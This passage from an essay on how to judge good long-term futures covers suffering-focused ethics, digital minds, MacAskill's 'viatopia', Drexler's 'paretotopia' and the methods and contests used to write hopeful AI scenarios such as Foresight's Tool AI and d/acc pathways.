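A more serious difficulty is that the strict version ranks an empty universe above almost any inhabited one, since almost any large future will contain someone who suffers terribly. Its defenders may answer that a future's being better does not permit every means of reaching it, and that killing people to prevent suffering would itself be wrong. This answer limits what the view implies people should do, but the view still ranks an empty universe above a galaxy full of happy people and one who suffers terribly.

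The strict version also gives tiny risks great weight, as in Infernotopia when goodness had an upper limit but badness had none. If no amount of bliss can outweigh extreme suffering, and people weigh outcomes by their probability, even a minute risk of such suffering outweighs any amount of bliss.

The saturation view avoids such results by setting a lower limit on value as well. Suppose one kind of suffering has already reached an intensity of 99 in one cell, which gives a badness of 0.99. Multiplying the suffering by about ten, to 999, raises the badness by only 0.009, to 0.999. Adding 0.01 of some new happiness to a dark cell is worth about 0.0099, which is slightly more. Multiplying the suffering by ten would therefore be an improvement if it also produced that tiny amount of happiness. In Forethought's draft, MacAskill calls this familiar objection to a floor on badness the "cheap suffering"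 problem, and he thinks such difficulties are the strongest argument against his view. He suggests setting the limit so low that the problem would arise only with astronomical numbers of near-identical sufferers, where intuitions may be unreliable. But digital minds could exist in such numbers, because they would be easy to copy.

MacAskill also considers placing the lower limit further from zero than the upper one. Some quantity and variety of suffering would then be too bad for any good lives to outweigh, which is part of the suffering-focused case. He says he is unsure whether this is a problem or an advantage.

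### Animals and digital minds

Most descriptions of good futures are about humans, but humans may be a tiny minority of the beings whose lives can go well or badly. Bostrom and his co-authors estimate that the resources that could support 10³⁵ biological human lives could instead run at least 10⁵⁸ human minds digitally, about 10²³ times as many. If those digital minds can feel, then on the total view the welfare of biological humans adds almost nothing to the value of such a future.

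Animals are the easier case, because even slight concern for them has more effect as a society gets richer. Bostrom and colleagues describe a planner who cares mostly about what consumers want and only slightly about animals. The planner permits factory farming while the society is poor and acts against it once the society is rich enough. A planner with no concern for animals would never act against it. Better meat substitutes might remove the conflict between consumers' wants and animal welfare, and a very rich civilisation could also help wild animals. This optimism depends on abundance coming with at least some concern for animals, and past growth has not ended factory farming.

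People may do great harm to digital minds without noticing. Bostrom uses the term "mind crime" for computations that are morally wrong in themselves, for example because they create and mistreat a sentient mind. Developers often generate large numbers of agents while training AI systems, and nobody can say with confidence how sophisticated an agent must be before it can suffer. A suffering agent may have no face or voice to show its distress. Digital minds may also have unfamiliar interests. Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that people could design an AI system with human-level intelligence and no interest in avoiding what would be slavery for a human.

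Theories of wellbeing disagree about that last possibility. If a digital worker wants only to serve, a preference theorist may find nothing wrong with its life. A hedonist would need to know how it feels, and an objective-list theorist may think it lacks autonomy whatever it wants or feels. Someone who values variety would object to leaving such minds out of the future altogether, because much of the possible variety would be lost.

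### Three futures compared

The criteria are easier to compare when applied to the same invented futures. Each of these futures is stable, and the numbers measure pleasure, where zero means a life that is neither good nor bad.

In the Blissful future, a trillion beings each have a welfare level of 100. Machines provide everything, and the inhabitants spend their lives in very similar states of deep contentment. They want nothing else, and they don't learn or attempt anything.

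In the Plural future, a trillion beings live in thousands of free and very different societies. Nearly all have a welfare level of 80, with lives full of effort, love and discovery. But one in a million is a digital mind whose owner torments it, and its welfare level is −1,000. The societies have agreed not to interfere with one another.

In the Human-only future, ten billion humans have a welfare level of 90. They are safe, healthy and rich, and they do interesting work. They also keep 100 billion farm animals, whose welfare level is −5, and rely on a trillion digital workers. Nobody has investigated whether these workers can feel, but if they can, their welfare level is also −5.

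| Criterion | Blissful | Plural | Human-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total pleasure | 100,000 billion | Just under 80,000 billion | 900 billion for humans; 400 billion with animals; −4,600 billion if the workers can feel |
| Average pleasure | 100 | About 80 | 90 for humans; about 4 with animals; about −4 if the workers can feel |
| Satisfied preferences | Excellent, if designed wants count | Good for nearly everyone | Good for the humans; unknown for the workers |
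| Objective list | Poor | Good for nearly everyone | Good for the humans |
| Variety (saturation view) | Poor | Best of the three | Mostly human kinds of good life |
| Fun theory | Poor | Good, except for the victims | Good for the humans |
| Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn's desiderata | Safe and generous, but leaves out cheap goods that many people value today | Permits mind crime | Fails the animals at trivial cost; may permit mind crime |
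| Suffering-focused | Best of the three | Unacceptable to those who reject all such trades | Unacceptable if any misery counts |

No future ranks first on every criterion. The criteria conflict much less over how to improve each future than over how to rank them, which is some support for the vector field approach. Sparing the animals in the Human-only future would cost its rich inhabitants almost nothing, and would be an improvement on every criterion that counts animals. Rescuing the victims in the Plural future would also be an improvement on nearly any account, if nothing else changed. It is less clear whether the desiderata support forcing the tormentors to stop, because epsilon-magnanimity covers only goals to which people have little objection apart from the cost, and here the objection is about freedom.

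More facts would settle some of the disputes. On the total view, the Human-only future is modestly good if the digital workers feel nothing and worse than an empty universe if they suffer. It would also help to know whether people could rescue the victims in the Plural future without starting a war.

Other disputes would remain even if everyone knew every fact. A hedonist and an objective-list theorist could read the mind of each person in the Blissful future and still disagree about whether that person was living well. Asking the inhabitants wouldn't help, since they would all say they were content, and the two theorists disagree about whether such contentment is enough. In the Plural future, the torment lowers total pleasure by only about one part in 80,000. A defender of the total view would take that as a reason to accept the torment. Knutsson would not, because he objects to using some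 people's gains to justify another's suffering, and that objection would apply just as much to a single victim.

People who give priority to preventing suffering would also disagree. The Plural future contains a million beings in extreme torment, and the Human-only future contains none. But the mild misery of the animals in the Human-only future adds up to 500 times as much suffering as that torment, and the total rises to 5,500 times as much if the workers can feel. People who add all suffering together will think the Human-only future is far worse, while those who give priority to the worst suffering will think the Plural future is worse, even if all the workers are miserable.

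## Judging a society by where it can still go

People who disagree about which future is best may still agree that some societies are better placed than others to find out. MacAskill makes this a criterion in *Viatopia*, his January 2026 essay for Forethought. A viatopia ("by way of this place") is a halfway stage at which society is "on track for a near-best future", even if nobody yet knows what that future would be like. MacAskill compares it to higher ground. Travellers lost in the wilderness may not know where they should end up, but they know they will choose better once they can see the terrain. Similarly, a teenager with no career in mind can tell that a good education will keep options open.

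The idea of viatopia is useful only if near-best futures are hard to reach. If ending poverty, ill health and tyranny would get humanity most of the way to one, people would probably get there without aiming at viatopia, as MacAskill acknowledges in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. He thinks near-best futures are much harder to reach than that, and expects humanity, if it survives, to achieve only 5 to 10 per cent of the possible value. Suppose a viatopia had an even chance of leading to a future worth 90 out of 100, and otherwise led to one worth nothing. Its expected value would be 45, at least four and a half times what MacAskill expects by default. Reaching viatopia would therefore be a eucatastrophe by Greaves's test, although nobody living there would yet know what the good future was.

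### Blueprints and repairs

MacAskill contrasts viatopia with utopianism, the approach of designing an ideal society and aiming straight for it. He expects any utopia people design today to look as dystopian to later generations as Plato's *Republic* does now.

The philosopher Karl Popper made a broader case against utopian planning in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He argued that there is no rational method for settling disagreements about the ideal state, so planners who disagree end up using force. Rebuilding a society also takes so long that people's ideals may change before it is finished. Rulers who need everyone to keep to the plan have a reason to silence complaints, so they don't hear about their mistakes. And if they change everything at once, nobody can tell which change caused which result. Popper preferred "piecemeal engineering", or tackling the most urgent evils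 one at a time through reforms small enough to learn from. The futurist Kevin Kelly later used "protopia" for a similar ideal, a society that keeps getting slightly better.

MacAskill sees a lot of merit in this outlook but thinks it isn't enough for the transition to superintelligence, when people will face many huge problems at once and need some way to rank them. Ranking by urgency would put a disease that kills people now ahead of a decision about who owns other star systems, which might hurt nobody for centuries but be impossible to undo. Popper's method also depends on being able to try something, see what happens and try something else, so it works badly for decisions that people can make only once.

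One reader of the essay asked for examples of actions that the two outlooks would disagree about, since reformers already pursue most of what MacAskill wants. His interviewer asked whether viatopia was slightly vacuous. MacAskill replied that it is a framework for organising people's thinking and "not the most substantive thing", but that it does lead to different recommendations. For example, a utopian might build an AI system that pursues classical utilitarianism, or some other favoured moral view, and hand control to it. A viatopian would think this a very bad idea, even if they thought classical utilitarianism was probably right.

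### Goods that any society could use

The political philosopher John Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things, such as health, freedom of thought and wealth, that rational people want whatever else they want. Citizens of a free society disagree about how to live, so Rawls needed a way to compare their situations that didn't depend on any one answer. MacAskill proposes a similar list of "societal primary goods" for whole societies. It includes material abundance, scientific and technological capability, and very low catastrophic risk. It also includes the ability to gain from trade and to coordinate well enough to avoid war and similar destructive contests.

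These goods are not equally useful for every aim. People whose ideal is a simple rural life may have little use for abundance or advanced technology, and may find it hard to keep their way of life among neighbours who have both. A more serious difficulty is that these goods are also useful for bad aims. A permanent dictatorship would benefit from all of them, and greater wealth and technology would help it carry out its mistaken plans on a larger scale.

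MacAskill therefore adds five conditions about how a society chooses its direction. It should keep a wide variety of futures possible. Its people should be able to reflect on their values and want to do so. Public deliberation should let better arguments win over time, and decision procedures should help people get as much of what they value as possible. Finally, these arrangements should be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. He calls the list provisional. In the interview he puts more weight on the questions behind it: how widely to distribute power, which beings should have it, and when and by what procedure to make the major decisions.

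### Existential security and the long reflection

In *The Precipice*, Ord had already proposed that humanity should first reach "existential security", meaning that existential risk is low and stays low. Keeping it low is the harder part. If the risk were a constant one in a thousand per century, humanity would have only about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand centuries. If the risk started at 10 per cent but halved every century, the chance of surviving indefinitely would be about 81 per cent. Existential security therefore requires escaping the present dangers and building lasting institutions that keep reducing risk.

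Ord and MacAskill have both argued that the long reflection should come next. This is a stable period, safe from calamity, in which people debate what makes a good life and work out what the most flourishing society would be. In MacAskill's terms, the long reflection is one possible design for a viatopia. Another would rely on compromise between groups that never come to agree. Forethought argued in 2025 that a mixture of partial moral agreement and trade may be the most likely route to a mostly-great future. A society could have the conditions for such trade without setting aside a period for reflection.

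Existential security is a narrower standard than viatopia, since a society could be safe without ever considering how to use that safety. The two standards may also call for different distributions of power. If many groups could each build a misaligned superintelligence or a terrible bioweapon, the safest arrangement might be to let very few people, or even one, control the dangerous technology. MacAskill says this is "not an insane view" and that many people who worry about existential risk hold it.

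He nevertheless favours spreading power widely. Any single ruler probably has mistaken moral views, and would probably still have them after reflection. The people who win absolute power are not a random sample either, and he points to Stalin, Hitler and Mao. Rulers with no equals also don't face the ordinary disagreement that makes people reconsider their values. These are good reasons to doubt that a dictatorship would reach a near-best future, but they don't show that a world of many powers would survive long enough to reach one. Someone who thinks the danger is very high could accept all these reasons and still want temporary tight control, but would have to explain how the controllers would later give up power.

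### Paretotopia

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, approaches the problem through people's interests instead of their values. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a 2018 talk, he asks which futures almost everyone would strongly prefer to the present. He calls the outcomes in which everyone gains greatly "Paretotopia", after "Pareto improvement", the economists' term for a change that helps some people and harms nobody.

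Drexler's argument depends on how much the total is about to grow. Suppose two parties each hold half a unit of resources, and each doubling of a party's resources benefits it equally. If the total grows by half and one party takes 90 per cent, the other falls from 0.5 to 0.15 units. If the total grows a thousandfold, the same split leaves the other party with 100 units, 200 times what it had.

The growth also changes what either party could gain by fighting. The table compares sharing the new resources equally with trying to seize them all, and shows how likely the attempt must be to succeed before it is worth making. It assumes that an aggressor who fails keeps what it started with. This understates the risk of fighting, because the loser of a war usually ends up with less.

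| Growth in total resources | Benefit of an equal share | Benefit of taking all the gains | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| By half | 0.41 | 0.69 | 59% |
| A thousandfold | 6.9 | 7.6 | 91% |

When people expect enormous growth, trying to take everything becomes a bad bet even for a party that would probably win. A later article, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, stresses that this works only if they expect the growth in time. Drexler therefore wants people to prepare agreements in advance, in terms that officials already take seriously, such as cheap solar power rather than energy on the scale of the solar system. Governments would then have a worked-out alternative ready when rapid change discredits the old assumptions. He hopes for policies acceptable to the US military, the Chinese Communist Party, billionaires and the rural poor.

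The result depends on logarithmic utility. A party that values every unit equally, for example because it wants to create as many happy lives as possible or build endless temples, needs only a 50 per cent chance of success in either row. Abundance also does less to satisfy people who care about rank. Drexler thinks relative wealth could stay as it is, with billionaires building starships and the global poor owning orbital spacecraft, but a party that wants to overtake a rival still has a reason to fight.

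Paretotopia is easier to recognise than viatopia, because people can report whether they would be better off. But a society could reach paretotopia without being on track for anything better. Every party to the bargain might gain enormously while agreeing that digital minds can be owned, since neither digital minds nor animals take part in the bargaining. MacAskill would ask whether the people who made such a bargain could later discover their mistake and undo it.

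### Openness that lasts

MacAskill wants a society to keep its options open while making its good arrangements hard to overturn. His interviewer pointed out that if lock-in were easy, a society could more easily make a good process permanent, but it would also be harder to stop someone from locking in a particular outcome.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill answers with "lock-out", his term for entrenching a process that is deliberately open-ended. His example is a ban on settling other star systems before 2100. Whoever leaves first may be impossible to overtake, so an early departure could decide who owns much of the universe before anyone has worked out how to share it. The ban is itself a large decision, but it is meant to preserve the choice for people who may understand it better. It would not be neutral, because those who want humanity to expand would have to wait, and someone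 who thinks space settlement would spread suffering might ask why the ban should ever end.

His historical model is the convention that wrote the United States Constitution, in which, as he recalls it, about 40 people spent three months agreeing on procedures that allowed later change. The example also shows that a process can allow change in general but prevent it on the question where the people who designed it were most mistaken. The convention did not represent women or enslaved people, and the Constitution forbade any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the import of slaves. Americans eventually abolished slavery by amendment, but only after a civil war.

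A society also has to close off some options to keep others open. If it leaves every future possible, someone could seize absolute power. It must prevent that, so it has to judge which options are worth keeping. A rule against permanent dictatorship is easy to defend on almost any moral view. Limits on creating new digital minds are much harder to defend, because they would protect existing voters at the expense of minds that might have had good lives.

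### Knowing that a society is on track

Whether a society is on track for a near-best future seems to depend on what that future is. MacAskill's analogies imply a reply, which is that people can judge a method without knowing where it will lead. Often they can. An accountant can trust a calculator with a sum that nobody has done before, but only because people have checked calculators on sums they could do by hand. People can't run the same kind of check on a procedure for discovering what makes a future good. They might point to past reforms that such procedures produced, but as Moorhouse and MacAskill observed, people naturally approve of the changes that gave them their own values.

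It is easier to tell when a society is off track. If its government jails critics, or most of its people rely on a source that lies to them, the society will probably miss its mistakes, whatever the right values are. This supports several of the steering conditions without requiring us to know the destination. It also makes viatopia look more like Popper's approach than MacAskill suggests, since its best-supported part is a list of evils to avoid. The definition sets no threshold for how likely a near-best future must be before a society counts as on track, so two people could agree about every fact and still disagree about whether they live in a viatopia.

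Requiring that better arguments win raises a related problem, because somebody has to decide which arguments are better. If a majority decides, the better argument is whichever persuades more people, and if experts decide, their standards become very hard to challenge. Many people may soon leave such judgements to AI advisers, and MacAskill says that a handful of people at a few companies currently largely decide how those advisers behave. He wants AI systems to help users reflect on their values and to have some broad, uncontroversial concern for society, but thinks it would be a mistake for them to tell people that Kant's ethics is true.

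This doesn't fully avoid the problem, because people also disagree about what counts as good reflection. A religious believer may see exposure to every counterargument as a temptation to resist, while a philosopher may see it as the purpose of reflection. A society can forbid bribery, threats and deception without deciding whether the believer or the philosopher is right. These rules remove some of the ways that bad arguments win, but they don't guarantee that good arguments will.

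### Who would build it

Readers of the Forethought newsletter doubted that people would do what the essay asks. One objected to its use of "we", arguing that if humanity could have a productive discussion about where it wants to go, it would already have had one. To this reader, expecting a useful consensus is itself a kind of utopianism. Another liked the goal but feared there would be too little public will to slow down before AI companies made irreversible changes.

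Jordan Arel addressed much the same worry a few months earlier in *Viatopia and Buy-In* (2025), which divides it into two problems: persuading people to reflect before they make large irreversible changes, and getting them to act on what they conclude. He argues that most people are content once their main needs are met and don't try to maximise anything. Advanced AI could satisfy them easily, so they would have little reason to oppose safeguards or a gradual improvement in how society makes decisions. A country that adopted viatopian restrictions alone might fall behind its rivals, so governments would need treaties that suit every side, and they could use AI to search for them.

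Arel also hopes for help from the AI companies, many of whose leaders signed principles in 2017 stating that advanced AI should benefit everyone. He concedes that such statements may be "safety washing" and that competition may push the companies away from that goal. His point about contentment is more persuasive, but it addresses only part of the problem. Satisfied people may not resist reflection, but they have little reason to start it or to make sacrifices for its conclusions. In the interview, MacAskill gives the example of people who accept every argument for vegetarianism but don't change how they live.

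Other readers thought that nobody needed to design a viatopia. One suggested that markets might be the best way to reach an unknown good future, provided governments prevented monopoly, taxed harmful side effects and redistributed wealth. Another replied that even perfect markets guarantee only that nobody can gain without someone else losing, which could be true even if one person had everything and eight billion were miserable. Economic theory implies that markets can reach a fair outcome after a suitable transfer of wealth, but the fairness then comes mainly from the transfer. The first reader agreed that redistribution was essential. The proposal is still useful because tax and competition law are far better understood than any new world institution, but it does little for beings that own nothing.

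The same reader also proposed keeping many kinds of society in existence and arranging their competition so that those with happier members spread. The difficulty is that somebody would have to design and enforce the rules, since without them the societies that spread might be the ones that work hardest or fight best.

One newsletter reader wondered whether a society should remain a viatopia forever, improving without ever settling on a final answer about how to live. Arel discusses a similar proposal by Cotton-Barratt for reflective governance, in which people think carefully at every step instead of waiting for one grand conclusion. This would help guard against a society confidently acting on a wrong answer. But open options are valuable mainly because someone may use them, and on some views a near-best future requires committing enormous resources to one purpose. A society that never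 committed itself would lose most of that value. It would also avoid the worst errors, so never committing may still be worthwhile for people who are very unsure.

A safe superintelligence might answer these questions better than humans could, but people will have to decide who builds it and whose instructions it follows before they can ask for its advice. MacAskill proposes an international convention that would meet once AI begins to improve itself rapidly. A panel of prominent researchers, including some sceptics, would judge when that point has come. He has also suggested that the convention's members might keep extending it as they discovered how much they still had to consider.

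MacAskill described *Viatopia* as the first essay in a series about what a good society after superintelligence would look like. Forethought's page *William MacAskill*, which lists his articles up to late April 2026, shows no later article with "viatopia" in the title. Several articles on the list address parts of the question, including the convention, an international project to build advanced AI, and world government.

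### Curing disease or gaining time

MacAskill's test case is whether to speed up AI to cure disease and create abundance as soon as possible, or to slow it down to gain wisdom, security and the ability to coordinate.

A utopian's advice depends on which utopia they want. Someone who is sure which values are right will care most that the first superintelligence has them. They may want a delay until engineers can instil those values reliably, but they have a strong reason to race if a rival with a different vision is close behind. Disease in the meantime hardly affects their decision if they expect their ideal society to last for millions of years.

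A piecemeal reformer starts from the people who are dying now, and MacAskill thinks this outlook tends to favor getting cures quickly. That doesn't follow if AI might also kill everyone soon, as his interviewer pointed out. About 60 million people die each year (MacAskill's round figure of 100 million is too high). Suppose AI would prevent every death from the day it arrived, so that a year's delay would mean 60 million more deaths. With eight billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives in expectation than it lost if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. MacAskill answers that such risks are hard to evaluate and that protopianism provides no way to decide which problem matters more. For extinction this seems too quick, because any reformer can count lives. His answer is stronger for a regime that entrenches itself without killing many people,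 since the main harm is to futures that a reformer of present evils doesn't consider.

From a viatopian perspective, avoiding a bad lock-in matters more than getting the benefits a few years earlier, which appears to favour going slowly. MacAskill wants to slow down or stop once AI is automating AI research, because he thinks that period will be the most dangerous, and people will by then have more capable AI to help them and more evidence about the risks. He does not support the pauses on training new AI models that he has seen campaigners propose. He thinks they would let less scrupulous developers catch up while everyone kept stockpiling chips, so that if anyone broke the pause, progress could be faster than before. He would even welcome faster improvements in algorithms now, because AI would then start automating AI research while the world had fewer chips, which would make the acceleration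 that followed slower. To prepare for a later slowdown, he supports tracking how many chips exist and planning how the United States and China could jointly destroy some of them.

Another viatopian could reject nearly all of this. Someone who thought governments could enforce a pause now, or would be too late if they waited, would recommend stopping sooner for the same ultimate reason. Viatopians can agree on what a delay should achieve and still disagree about when to delay, because the timing depends on predictions about rivals, chips and the speed of research.

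Some proposals set different speeds for different uses of AI. Arel would slow dangerous applications while speeding up those for health, education and wise government. Qureshi, in *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, recommends quickly building tools that help people think clearly and coordinate, so that they are better equipped when they face the hardest decisions. This approach works best with specialised tools and is much harder with general-purpose systems, because a model good enough at biology to design a cure may also be able to help someone design a pathogen, and a tool that helps governments plan wisely would also help a bad government.

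## How hopeful scenarios about AI are written

Recommending that some uses of AI be sped up and others slowed down is much easier than describing how that would happen and what world it would lead to. People who write hopeful scenarios try to describe both, mostly with two techniques. Worldbuilding, which novelists and screenwriters also use, means inventing a detailed and consistent world. Backcasting means starting from a described future and working backwards to the steps that would lead to it. The energy researcher John Robinson named backcasting in 1982. He proposed that governments decide what kind of energy system they want and then work out whether and how they could get it, instead of forecasting demand and planning to meet it.

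### The procedure

The writer starts with a wish and narrows it to a specific question by choosing a date and a few fixed assumptions. For example, a writer who wants a future with plenty of new antibiotics might choose the year 2035 and assume that there has been no major war and that AI systems do nothing important without human approval.

The writer then uses these assumptions and their own values to describe the world of 2035, including its laws, its technologies and some ordinary lives. Describing one nurse's day is useful because it raises questions that the writer could skip in a summary, such as who pays for a drug that her hospital keeps in reserve and rarely uses.

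The writer next checks whether the parts of this description fit together. Cheap antibiotics in every pharmacy would soon breed resistant bacteria, so this world needs strict rules on prescribing, but those rules would leave drug companies with few sales. The writer might add a public fund that pays companies for each new antibiotic, however little doctors use it. The corrected world often has an institution that the first draft lacked.

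The writer works backwards only after correcting the imagined world, turning it into a chain of dated steps. For patients to have the drugs by 2035, companies must begin trials by about 2029. They won't pay for trials unless they expect the fund to exist, so governments must agree on it by 2028, and someone must draft the proposal before that. The chain should end with something a person could do now.

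The writer then looks through the chain for tensions, where one good thing gets in the way of another. For example, if governments restrict access to the AI model that designs the antibiotics so that nobody can use it to make a pathogen, researchers in poor countries may lose a tool they need. This produces a list of the writer's choices that readers might make differently.

Finally, the writer publishes the scenario and asks for criticism. Specialists may find a step that cannot work, and forecasters can estimate how likely each step is to happen by its date. The writer can then revise the scenario or abandon it.

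### A contest for worlds in 2045

In 2022, the Future of Life Institute ran a worldbuilding contest in which teams had to describe a plausible, aspirational world in 2045 that was consistent with the institute's ground rules. Under these rules, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can, has existed for at least five years and is transforming one sector after another. The United States, the European Union and China maintain an uneasy balance of power, while India, Africa and South America are rising quickly. There have been no major wars or other global catastrophes, and the future looks bright.

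In *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes*, the Future of Life Institute asked each team for a timeline from 2022 to 2045, with at least two events and one statistic for every year. Teams also had to write two short stories about a day in 2045, answer 14 questions, and make a picture, film or piece of music. Some questions made it hard to describe a world without losers. For example, teams had to give the life expectancy of the richest 1 per cent and of the poorest 20 per cent, and say which human rights people enjoyed more than in 2022 and which they enjoyed less.

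According to the Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition*, 144 teams entered, made up of 352 people from 44 countries, and 20 teams reached the final. The institute offered $20,000 for first prize and $10,000 for each of two second prizes. One second prize went to a joint team from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, according to CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022). *FLI podcast series "Imagine A World"* introduces the podcast in which the institute later discussed the eight winning worlds. The first episode is about new ways of governing that help people coordinate.

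The institute hoped the timelines would give it policy ideas. It said several of its policy initiatives had begun at an earlier worldbuilding event in 2019, but did not name them, so outsiders can't easily check how much the worldbuilding contributed.

Readers of the announcement mostly argued about the ground rules. One expected superintelligence within a couple of years of AGI, followed by a singularity, a change too fast and deep for anyone to foresee. On that view, no story that obeyed the rules could be plausible. Another worried that stories set in such a world would teach people false assumptions. Someone partly responsible for the rules replied that the organisers wanted a scenario that was "interesting (AGI) but not too interesting", and that they had kept the rest of the world familiar to change one thing at a time. He added that rapid takeoff was not guaranteed, since forecasters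 on the website Metaculus gave about a 20 per cent chance that takeoff would last more than 60 months.

Another reader defended the rules with a calculation. In one influential definition of slow takeoff, the world economy doubles over eight years before it first doubles over two. Doubling in eight years means growth of about 9 per cent a year. If growth reaches that rate halfway through the eight years, and "AGI" means the AI that exists at that point, four years of the slow doubling remain. The fast doubling takes another two, so a singularity is more than six years away. The sceptics replied that even this much growth would upset the balance of power. The calculation shows that the rules are consistent, but only if "AGI" means something fairly modest.

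### A workshop, a course and a set of thirteen

The Foresight Institute tried a much quicker version at its Existential Hope Day in San Francisco on 27 February 2023. *Existential Hope Day 2023* (Duettmann and Erkers, 2023) records six short scenarios from the workshop.

| Scenario | What the future is like | Obstacles or dates |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic revolution | AI helps people learn much faster and resolve conflicts; everyone has access to education | Protecting privacy; preventing a few people from controlling AI |
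| Multigenerational habitat in space | People live on Earth and in space, with cheap energy and hands-on education | None |
| AI-enabled personal flourishing | AI gives people feedback that helps them act on their deeper values | People must align AI with their values and put in effort themselves |
| Good singularity | A basic income supports everyone, and technology advances at the best rate | Fewer wars and a more popular US Congress after 10 years; complete after 50 |
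| Flying cows | Clean energy powers flying e-bikes, and computing is decentralised | Climate change; corporate control of AI |
| Human-AI partnership (Paretotopia) | AI mediates between communities, and everyone gains from abundance | None |

None of these scenarios describes the steps that would lead to it from the present. "Flying cows" names climate change and corporate control of AI as massive challenges but does not explain how anyone overcame them. In "Good singularity", AI is already aligned with human values, but achieving that alignment is the problem that most worries people who study the subject. A workshop can be a good way to find out what participants want, but these results contain almost nothing a planner could use.

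Foresight has since taught the whole procedure to beginners in a free online course, which the Future of Life Institute's *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology* dates to February 2025. Students learn worldbuilding and backcasting so that they can write their own scenarios for 2035. In an online announcement, elte wrote that the course would probably not offer new concepts to people who already worried about AI, and that it was meant to bring in newcomers, especially those without a technical background.

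Existential Hope's *AI Futures Worldbuilding Course* takes about an hour and a half and includes guest lectures on topics such as jobs, government and "red teaming", which means looking for ways a plan could fail. Foresight also ran a $10,000 challenge, which closed on 30 June 2026, for people who had completed the course. The course gives four judging criteria: imagination, ambition grounded in reality, coherence and hopefulness. The second requires a traceable path from the present to the imagined world, but none of the criteria concerns how likely that path is.

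Students' worlds appear in an online gallery. In "Promptopia 2035", AI exists mainly as tools. In "The Dawn of the Living Council", centralised corporate networks have failed and open-source AI has replaced them. These worlds resemble the two futures that Foresight promotes, so the gallery is weak evidence of what people would imagine without guidance.

*Tomorrow's AI*, an interactive website that the Future of Life Institute launched on 12 August 2025, presents 13 research-based scenarios of how advanced AI could change the world "for better or worse". Readers can compare good and bad outcomes and decide for themselves which paths humanity should pursue. Hopeful scenarios alone would make it harder for them to judge what could go wrong.

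### AI Pathways

Foresight Institute's most detailed attempt at writing hopeful scenarios is AI Pathways, a pair of scenarios for 2035 published in August 2025. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote both, drawing on expert interviews and several rounds of comments. In its launch post, Foresight describes them as a response to a debate that concentrates on AGI, short timelines and centralised control. One scenario is about Tool AI and the other is about d/acc (decentralised, democratic, defensive acceleration).

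#### Tool AI

In Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways*, Petrini and Erkers define Tool AI as advanced, controllable systems, often narrow in scope, that speed up progress without replacing human judgement. One example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which has helped biologists greatly but doesn't make plans or act on its own. Petrini and Erkers explore whether such systems could provide many of the benefits people expect from AGI.

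Good tools are not enough to bring this future about, because AI agents, which pursue goals by taking many actions on their own, have a commercial advantage. A company whose AI makes purchases can move faster and with fewer staff than one whose AI only recommends them, because a person must approve each recommendation. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that competition would therefore favour agents.

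The Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements (with Anthony Aguirre)* describes some conditions that might counter this. Aguirre, the institute's chief executive and a contributor to the Tool AI scenario, wants legal liability, limits on access, external guardrails and international cooperation. Liability could reduce the agents' advantage if companies had to pay for the harm unsupervised systems caused.

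The scenario's main drawback is that human approval takes time, which would delay cures and other benefits. Erkers discussed this trade-off between safety and speed in the Future of Life Institute's *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025). Foresight also asked Aguirre to stress-test the scenario's incentives and plausibility. Another difficulty is that a developer can turn a capable tool into something like an agent by having a simple program call it repeatedly and act on its answers, so regulators would have to watch how people use a system as well as how its makers designed it.

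#### d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, introduced the term "d/acc" in a 2023 essay. According to the blog post *d/acc*, he was responding to "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, whose supporters want to speed up technology in general. Buterin wanted people to choose which technologies to accelerate.

The scenario depends on the idea that some technologies help defenders more than attackers. Better air filters, for example, protect people from a dangerous virus whoever made it, and are of little use as weapons. If people develop enough of these technologies first, they can share more powerful ones widely without letting the most reckless user endanger everyone.

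The hopeful scenarios depend on bottom-up coordination, infrastructure that protects privacy, and systems that keep working when parts of them fail. For example, several hospitals might train a shared medical model without showing one another their patients' records. No single company would need to hold all the data, and an attack on one hospital would not expose every patient's records.

Erkers also discussed the drawbacks of decentralisation in the same podcast. If powerful AI is widely available, criminals can use it too, and a world with no central authority may respond slowly when everyone has to act together. The scenario is also hard to write. Foresight says that d/acc has often been abstract, partly because its supporters deliberately leave room for many different approaches. A concrete account has to choose one of them, but a reader might support d/acc because they do not want one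 group to choose for everyone.

#### How far the two futures have been tested

Petrini and Erkers gave each scenario a timeline leading to 2035, and Metaculus published forecasting questions about key milestones. Foresight offered $5,000 in prizes for the eight people who wrote the best comments on the questions. The questions stay open until 2030, about halfway through the period, so the forecasts can show whether either scenario is on schedule by then, but not whether it comes about.

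Foresight Institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* describes the scenarios as starting points for critique and "not predictions or endorsements". Thirteen people contributed interviews or comments to each. They include well-informed specialists, such as the economist Anton Korinek on Tool AI, but many were already sympathetic to the project. Buterin and two people from Foresight contributed to the scenario based on Buterin's own idea. Cotton-Barratt, who helped coin "existential hope", contributed to the other. Such contributors can improve a scenario's details, but companies that sell agents, or officials who want central control, might have objected to its basic assumptions.

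The two futures may also conflict, because somebody would probably have to enforce a rule on all developers to keep them from building agents, which is a problem for people who want power to be decentralised. The two are easiest to combine when the tools are narrow and mainly defensive, such as software that finds and repairs security flaws, although attackers can also use such software to find flaws to exploit.

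### What 2026 has done to the assumptions

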